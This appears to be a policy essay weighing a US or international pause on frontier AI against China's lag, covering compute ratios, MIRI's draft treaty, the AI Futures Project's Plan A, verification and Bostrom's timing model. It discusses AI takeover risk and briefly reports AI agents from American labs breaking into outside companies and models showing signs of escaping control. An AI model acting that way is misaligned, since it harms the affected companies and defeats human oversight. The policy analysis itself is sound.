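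CAISI combined its test results using a method that psychologists apply to exams. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

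A similar disagreement followed the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A week later, British and American government testers published an assessment of its hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

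Most other estimates are between four and nine months. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a lower estimate of two to three months.

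The gap in computing power is much larger. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American compute at about seven times China's, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten times. China can be far behind in chips and only months behind in models because even American companies use just a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. A lab with few chips can also use them more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

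### What copying does to the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has a raw lead of four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. The second figure is longer because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese labs use methods that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation). If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would soon have nothing new to copy. *America First* likewise predicts that slowing American AI would also slow open models in the rest of the world.

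If China took 12 months to make the progress that American labs made in six, it would be moving at half their speed. The table assumes a six-month American lead and shows how many months China would need to catch up at various hypothetical speeds, relative to the current American speed.

| American labs' speed | China at half speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
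| Halted | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| One quarter | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| One half | Never | 24 | 12 |

Pacing could therefore last much longer than a halt. But American labs that only slowed down would keep producing new models for China to copy, so China would probably advance faster than during a halt. A government that wanted to keep half of its lead in reserve would also have only half as much time.

The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% research compute cap to cause a year's delay, which could use up the whole US lead.

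New American restrictions may change these figures. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and American labs moved in November 2026 against the smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and American model outputs that Chinese labs had relied on. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). But a halt would slow Chinese labs by less if they can no longer copy much, so adding the full effect of the restrictions to the full effect of a halt would overstate the combined delay.

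### The argument from computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing its lead over China. Parrack was unsure at first but came to think it could, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research.

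Compute is becoming more useful in research as AI does more of the work. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and AI researchers at once, but its research doesn't speed up in proportion because not all of it can be done in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab would need four times the compute to double its speed.

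An American lab could therefore use part of its lead for safety and security, then match its Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. If a Chinese lab put 64% of its compute into capability research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute could match it with about 18% of its own, slightly more than a 15% cap would allow. This calculation leaves out copying, which would help the Chinese lab, and any advantage the American lab got from using better models in its research.

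Parrack also values the chips left over after research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matched that half unit, it would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. It could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker and still have more AI workers elsewhere. If three American labs each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 15. However, having more AI workers might not help much against a rival with much better models.

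Parrack thinks slowing down might even lose no time overall, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Avoiding such delays is a good reason not to be reckless, but the time saved can't make up for much of a year-long slowdown.

### Pooled chips and failed export controls

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail: China could pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls could fail, or the United States could lose its lead by accident.

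Pooling would shrink the American advantage without removing it. Suppose the leading American lab had a quarter of American compute, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, the lab would have 2.25 times as much as all of China. By the square-root rule, its research would be 1.5 times as fast at equal capability, instead of 1.9 times. To match a Chinese project that put 64% of China's compute into capability research, the American lab would have to put in 28% of its own, nearly twice what a 15% cap would allow.

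Failed export controls are a larger danger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under loose and strict controls. The last column of the table applies Parrack's and Larsen and Dean's figures to each ratio, assuming that the leading American lab's advantage changes in proportion to the national one. The comparison is rough because the groups count chips differently.

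| Situation | US compute relative to China's | Share of compute an American lab needs to match its Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Loose controls in 2030, China's chipmaking succeeds | 3 times | 55% |
| Loose controls in 2030, it does not | 5 times | 33% |
| Parrack's present estimate | 9 times | 18% |
| Strict controls in 2027 | 12 times | 14% |
| Strict controls in 2030, China's chipmaking succeeds | 5 times | 33% |
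| Strict controls in 2030, it does not | 17 times | 10% |

A slowdown that looks short enough to keep the United States ahead now might therefore let China catch up if it happened in 2030. Strict controls would help a great deal in the next year or two, but by the end of the decade China's own chipmaking matters at least as much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's chipmaking. If he is right, they could make a long slowdown riskier even if they made a short one safer.

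Smuggling already weakens the controls. In *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times as many server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Goods that pass through other countries explain much of the difference, and some of the servers are ordinary. But those that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of about $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware. They count at least $11 billion worth in 2026.

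On November 19 the US government issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centers and requires licenses for exports to five countries where diversion is likely. Rhodium expects policy to remain muddled because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The rows of the table that assume strict controls are therefore optimistic.

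### Theft

Spying could remove the American lead whether or not American labs slow down. Parrack writes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or copy the methods behind it. American labs are not on course to be secure against a capable state, and they would probably need the government's help to become so. The AI Futures Project warns that if they race to superhuman AI without that security, China could have superhuman AI right after they do.

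Both therefore argue that slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead later. Suppose securing the labs takes a year, and China steals the best American model just before the work is finished. The theft brings China about level with the United States whether the labs have raced or slowed down. But if the labs have spent the year at half speed, China gets a weaker model than if they had raced, and the American labs then go through the more dangerous levels of capability with good security and more compute than China.

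*The Free World Must Prevail*, a much more hawkish essay from Situational Awareness, also argues that the American lead depends on security. It favors winning the race but predicts that China will be competitive unless American labs drastically improve their security. It argues that each month of lead matters because a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

The argument works only if somebody uses the time to improve security. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff to security during their slowdowns in 2026, but neither has shown that it could keep out a determined state. Some ways of slowing down could also make copying easier. For example, Larsen and Dean's cap would move compute from research to customers, and Chinese labs distill the models that American companies sell by training their own models on the outputs. The American companies would need to get better at detecting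 customers who collect outputs for distillation.

### If the estimates are wrong

The AI Futures Project says the United States can avoid losing its lead by accident if it speeds up again when China gets close. It would have to notice in time. Government testers could publish results for Kimi K3 a week after its release, but they can't test a model that a Chinese lab or the Chinese military keeps secret. Published estimates of the lead also leave out the strongest unreleased American models, so the real lead could be larger or smaller than estimated.

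If the lead is two months, as the Asia Society's lower figure implies, and China could keep up its present speed without American help, China would catch up two months after a halt began. A US government that had planned for a year would discover its mistake far too late. It could reduce this danger by slowing down in steps and measuring the gap after each one, or by choosing pacing instead of a halt.

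In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that losing the lead in AI could be permanent. When the United States feared falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, it could build more of them. But Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, said on a podcast that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI might never catch up, because the leader's AI would keep building better AI.

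The same reasoning gives some support to a slowdown that ends early. If better AI lets a leader pull away, American labs that resume while still ahead should pull away. But a late restart would then be much worse, and the slowdown would improve safety most at about the time when a small lead mattered most. The Asia Society doubts that any lead would be decisive, since AI development has no clear finish line and competitors can copy what the leader builds. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

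### Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

The worry that a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of its AI is easy to confuse with the worry that the Chinese government would misuse AI it did control. Anthropic is mostly concerned with power, and describes one future where democracies keep their compute advantage and set the rules for AI, and another where Chinese firms exploit loopholes and catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei and others rarely say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, or how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh everything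 else.

There is some evidence that the leading Chinese models are easier to misuse. Many are open-weight, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily bypass the safeguards on such models because nobody controls access to them. This is a disadvantage if a model can help criminals break into computers, but it is weak evidence about which country's models are more likely to escape human control. The agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 came from American labs, including the one that presents itself as the most careful.

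A Chinese lab that had just caught up might still be more dangerous, because a close race gives both sides a reason to cut corners. Illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project's example of a monthly risk limit show how much this could matter. The example assumes a 75% risk of a takeover if American labs go at full speed, and about 40% if they slow down and stay ahead. If they had a probability p of losing the lead by slowing down, and a Chinese lead meant certain disaster, the total risk would be 40% + p × 60%. Slowing down would still be safer as long as p was below 58%.

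Someone who thinks the danger is much lower will reach a different answer. Suppose full speed carries a 10% risk of disaster and a slowdown cuts it to 5%. If a Chinese lead meant certain disaster, slowing down would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead was below about 5%. If a Chinese lead carried a 30% risk, that limit would rise to 20%. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore agree about how far ahead the United States is and disagree mainly about how dangerous its labs are.

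## An international halt, and whether it could be ready in time

If China stopped too, the United States could pause for much longer than its lead would last. Two groups have described in detail how such an agreement might work. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would stop AI progress for decades if necessary. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan that would stop training for about a year, then let progress continue slowly under joint supervision.

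### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a treaty that nearly every country would join, run by the United States and China through a council in which each had a veto.

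The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, if the model already exists and the training is to improve it | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally repeat that run. People could still use existing models.

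To enforce the limits, the treaty would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect few individuals. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they could reach 10²³ in about 73 days, or in five months at a more realistic half speed. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing large new models than at preventing illegal improvements to old ones.

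Verification would start with finding the world's AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to monitored facilities to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of this work.

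The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, which could make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to tell anyone. Progress might slow even without a research ban, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable new methods depend on large-scale training. But a single discovery could still undermine the treaty with little warning.

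A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research, in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows.

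If a country cheated or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on chip sales, and could then take stronger action to disrupt its AI development. They might have little time, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place and a country that withdrew could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

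### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. It follows *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 forecast, whose two endings compared racing with a short pause by the leader. In the "race" ending, the United States and China rush ahead and AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American project stops at a crucial moment, makes its AI safer and narrowly avoids disaster. *AI 2040* adds a deal with China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

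Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main steps:

- **2029.** The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their AI chips, admit inspectors and stop all new training. Companies can still run existing models. Most other countries join by the end of the year.
- **2030–2035.** Training resumes slowly. Developers publish almost all their research, so rivals and auditors can spot dangerous practices.
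- **2035.** Progress pauses when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Large numbers of these systems work on alignment.
- **2040.** Regulators cautiously allow development to continue to superintelligence.

China has reasons to accept a deal. It is behind, so holding both countries to the same pace would improve its position, and it also worries about losing control of AI. AI Futures Project researchers estimate that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning the race under Plan A. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would slow America. But China would get that benefit without cheating, so it has good reason to sign and not to risk the deal by cheating.

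The two sides would not have to trust each other. Owners of large data centers would declare their purchases, suppliers would declare their sales, and analysts from many countries would compare the lists. By the end of the first year, each side would be confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, estimates that 1.5% might escape detection. The remaining compute would go to licensed data centers that both countries could inspect.

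Hamamoto's figures imply that the world would have the equivalent of about 280 million H100s when the deal began, so even 1% would equal about 2.8 million. In theory, those could perform the 10²⁴ operations banned by MIRI's treaty in about six minutes.

A secret project of that size would be more dangerous under a complete halt than under Plan A. During a halt, it could overtake the most advanced legal AI, which would no longer be improving, while under Plan A it would have to catch up with legal projects that had far more chips and were still improving. Alexander reports that the team calculated a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A is meant to finish the most important safety work before then.

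### If the deal breaks down

A collapse of Plan A could be worse than a collapse of MIRI's treaty, because governments would have let companies build many more chips and more capable models. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, more than 200 times as many as in 2029. If nobody destroyed those chips, their availability could make a new race extremely fast.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. China could threaten the American data centers in the same way. Each country would lose most of the chips it had gained since the deal, without anyone having to attack a city.

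This is a clever way to limit the damage, but both countries would have to accept an unusual vulnerability in advance. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that Canadian voters would agree to host thousands of Chinese data centers. Destroying chips also would not erase what researchers had learned. Plan A tries to reduce that problem by relying for progress on larger computers, which a government can switch off, and discouraging better methods, which it cannot recall once they are published.

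A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A should go further and restrict who may learn about advanced methods. Otherwise, published research could spread an accidentally discovered method so efficient that people could build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Another reader saw a danger in secrecy too. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each would have a reason to cheat, because it could use the method without the other finding out.

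### Stopping completely or moving slowly

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks it might be better than Plan A. It still recommends Plan A, mainly because it expects a halt to collapse "within a decade or so". The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after researchers had learned little because they had only old models to study, the next race would be almost as dangerous as this one.

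MIRI's researchers are more worried that the halt would end too early. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would keep the halt in place until alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed on what works. Governments would also need to control misuse and set up a closely monitored international project first.

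The choice also depends on whether stronger AI would help with alignment research. Plan A relies on expert-level AI to do most of that research inside data centers it could not escape. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects people and AI systems working together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely.

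The trials of AI agents as researchers give each side some support. Plan A looks better if agents can score most of the remaining alignment problems, while Soares's worry is more serious if most of them require judgment.

### How the plans compare

The AI Futures Project also considered what might happen without an international deal. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. In Plan D, companies race at almost full speed but devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Plan C comes closest to relying on a careful lab.

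The table gives Lifland's median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column is the range of five team members' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Time from Automated Coder to AI capable of takeover | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
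| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland reached these figures by judgment, assuming that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029 and averaging over better and worse ways of carrying it out. The team did model some of the inputs, such as the total work safety researchers would do, which it estimates at about a million years under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. But nobody can calculate the risk of takeover from years of research with any confidence. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

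His colleagues disagree most about the careful lab. For Plan C, Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, put the risk at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan A, the team's estimates range only from 19% to 30%. So although the team agrees fairly closely on how safe a deal would be, it disagrees on how much safer a deal would be than a careful lab.

With Lifland's figures in the earlier formula, R_P is 28% and the risk of relying on the lab is 60%. If a failed attempt at a deal led to an all-out race, R_F would be 75%, and the attempt would need about a 32% chance of success to break even, which is more than twice the team's highest estimate. In that case, an attempt with a 15% chance of success would raise the risk to about 68%. If a failed attempt left the careful lab where it was, R_F would be 60% and any chance of success would reduce the risk.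 A 15% chance would lower it to about 55%.

On these numbers, a careful lab should support a deal but should not give up its lead in the hope of getting one. Greenblatt's figures support this conclusion more strongly. In 2025 he put the risk at 7% under strong international cooperation and 45% in a race. If the careful lab's risk is 20%, an attempt at a deal that led to a race if it failed would need a 66% chance of success to match the careful lab's safety.

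### What a responsible company should do without a deal

Greenblatt and Larsen have drafted a roadmap for a company in Plan C's position. It assumes that the company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and that its managers will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover. They recommend that the company keep scaling until its models could automate both AI research and safety research, then pause and spend most of its lead making those models trustworthy. The company would eventually let the models manage the development of their successors, and it should save a little of its lead so that they can proceed carefully too.

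The company should also try to make a government-backed slowdown more likely. Its models could help develop ways to verify an agreement, search for hidden data centers and show officials what dangerous AI can do. If alignment looked too hard, the company could let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety research that they could use. This would also give governments strong evidence that the company meant its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen think a chief executive would be very unlikely to agree to this.

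Even this demanding version of a careful lab may not be careful enough. The draft roadmap describes a takeover as arguably its most likely outcome, because the company would have so little time. Anthropic's current policy is less demanding, because it does not commit the company to pause in a close race against a careless rival.

### The case that a pause would come too late

The timing objection is that dangerous AI will arrive before governments can agree on a pause and build the means to verify it, and that a late or poorly enforced pause could be worse than none.

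Several well-informed forecasters expect dangerous AI soon. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and in its race scenario superintelligence follows about a year later. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the president does not propose a deal until 2029, so anyone who expects dangerous AI before then should expect Plan A to start too late.

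Arms control has rarely moved that fast. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START in 1991. If talks on an AI treaty began at the end of 2026 and took as long, the treaty would be ready at the end of 2035. The comparison is rough, because frightened governments might move much faster. But an AI treaty would be harder in some ways, since it would have to cover private companies and stop research as well as count equipment.

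Verification adds another delay. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to prepare. If governments waited for a deal in early 2029 before starting, the equipment would be ready between early 2030 and early 2031. That is close to or after the team's latest median for Automated Coder. Alexander supports Plan A and has recommended grants to organizations building the technology, so the estimate is probably not pessimistic.

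A late start would also make the pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that if a company has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control how people use it as well as prevent further training. If the model can do AI research, it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on chips. By then, more chips would have spread around the world, and governments might have built secret data centers. The AI Futures Project worries much more about secret projects if a deal begins after Automated Coder arrives.

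The objection is a strong argument against waiting for an emergency and then negotiating a complete treaty, but a weaker argument that a late pause would be worse than none. A late pause would still remove step hazard while it lasted. It would do more harm than good mainly if only cautious developers stopped, or if it collapsed and released a large overhang.

### What could be ready sooner

Governments could begin with a crude stop and improve it later. Plan A does this in its first year, when inspectors mostly have to confirm that no new training is taking place, which is easier than deciding which training is safe. Switching off most AI chips would be even easier to verify, because a large data center uses far less power when idle than when running. This would need little new technology, but customers would lose services and safety researchers would lose computing power. Governments could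 probably sustain the shutdown only for a short time, and it would not reach chips they had failed to find.

The United States could also act before reaching an agreement. *AI 2040* puts the international deal first, but in August the AI Futures Project wrote that it might be better to start with domestic rules and then expand them. American officials could enforce those rules without waiting for Chinese inspectors. Kokotajlo proposed in the Senate testimony that leading labs cut the share of their compute used for AI research from about half to around 10%. The American lead limits how long the United States could wait for China to join, but even a few months would be useful if negotiations were already under way.

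Preparing now would save the most time. If engineers started on verification equipment at the end of 2026, by Alexander's estimate it would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, before the next president takes office. Governments could then negotiate over a system that already worked. They could also start tracking chips, which gets harder as more of them spread. This work would be useful even to officials who hope never to order a pause.

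MIRI's staged version of the treaty follows similar reasoning. Countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add stronger limits as political support grew. But each stage takes time, so this approach would suit forecasts of dangerous AI in the mid-2030s much better than forecasts of 2028.

### Whether governments would agree

When Scher and colleagues finished their draft in 2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept it. Scher's group expected leaders to change their minds once they understood the danger. The AI Futures Project is less hopeful, since its members give Plan A at most a 15% chance.

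Chinese official language has since become more serious. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders will not take the danger seriously. But it does not offer to stop, and accepting foreign inspectors is much harder than warning about a race.

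Al Jazeera reported the same month that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. If countries met that deadline, the framework would exist by late 2027, before most of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder. But the framework could be much weaker than a limit on training, and the United States and China would still have to agree on verification.

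The American government may be the larger obstacle. Trump has rejected slowing down, and the White House accord does not require it. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that a future president makes good decisions. It aims to keep Chinese behavior realistic, so it is a better test of whether China would accept an American offer than of whether America would make one.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

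Carlsmith worries that whoever enforces a pause might abuse that power, and this worry applies to both plans. MIRI's treaty would let governments track researchers, enter data centers and punish countries that had never joined. Two governments would hold vetoes over the whole system. An attempt to destroy another country's data centers could start a war, even if it was meant to prevent something worse.

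Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but think a race would concentrate power more. If a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict nuclear research and control exports without becoming dictatorships. This reply is fair for chips, which resemble other dangerous equipment, but less reassuring about research, because a ban would restrict what thousands of scientists may study and say in a field with many ordinary uses.

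The treaty's limits on research also reduce how strict its limits on hardware need to be. If research continued and methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate to keep the same protection. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly to avoid that kind of surveillance. Rejecting limits on research as too intrusive would therefore mean accepting either more intrusive limits on hardware or a shorter pause.

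Plan A spreads power more widely. Publishing research would let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders and make it harder for anyone to hide secret loyalties in a model. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected that expanding state power in the name of transparency has its own risks. The team replied that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies and that openness would let the public see how it used them.

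Lifland's estimates include some of this danger. Under Plan A, he gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, which leaves about a 30% chance that people keep control of AI and the future is still bad or disappointing. If there is no takeover, he puts the chance of a great future at about 58% under Plan A, 50% under Plan C and 40% in a race. He evidently does not expect the powers needed for a deal to cancel out its benefits. Someone who trusts governments less than companies could reasonably reverse the order of those last three estimates, and would then need to expect a much larger reduction in takeover risk to support a halt.

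## When a pause would be worth most

A pause can come too early or too late. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, have each argued that a pause would do more good late in AI development than early. Bostrom (2026) models this mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he looks for the best timing for people alive today, which doesn't always have the lowest risk of catastrophe.

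### What Bostrom's model maximizes

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. He asks when to put it into wide use to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive. Later versions of the calculation also count how good those lives are. He does not count people not yet born.

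Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

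### A calculation with numbers

Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next version has four inputs:

- p, the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today
- g, the fraction by which safety research cuts that risk each year
- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%

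If r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p·e^(−rt). Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p·e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect afterward, which they get only if they survive both the wait and the launch. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years.

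| Delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 668 years |

A 30-year wait makes the launch far safer, but more than half of the people it was meant to save would already be dead. Bostrom's best delays for other starting points vary widely:

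| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk starts high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

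Bostrom then adds other considerations, one at a time, to the example where the best delay is 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if extra years of life are also worth less to people who already expect many.

The death rate matters more than any of these. The model's constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.75% of people die each year, so it greatly overstates how many would die during a short wait. At the actual rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But with a realistic death rate, many of the short delays in the table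 would still be considerably longer.

### Why a late pause could do more

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built AGI, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easiest problems. He divides the research into phases and tries several sets of invented rates of progress. In the set below, AGI is five years away. The last column assumes a starting risk of 50%.

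| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| 2a: first study of the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 21% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| 2d: basic research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best plan here is to pause for 1.3 years after building AGI and launch at the end of phase 2b. An extra year of research before AGI would cut the 30% risk to about 27%, while a pause of only 3.6 months after AGI would cut it to 21%.

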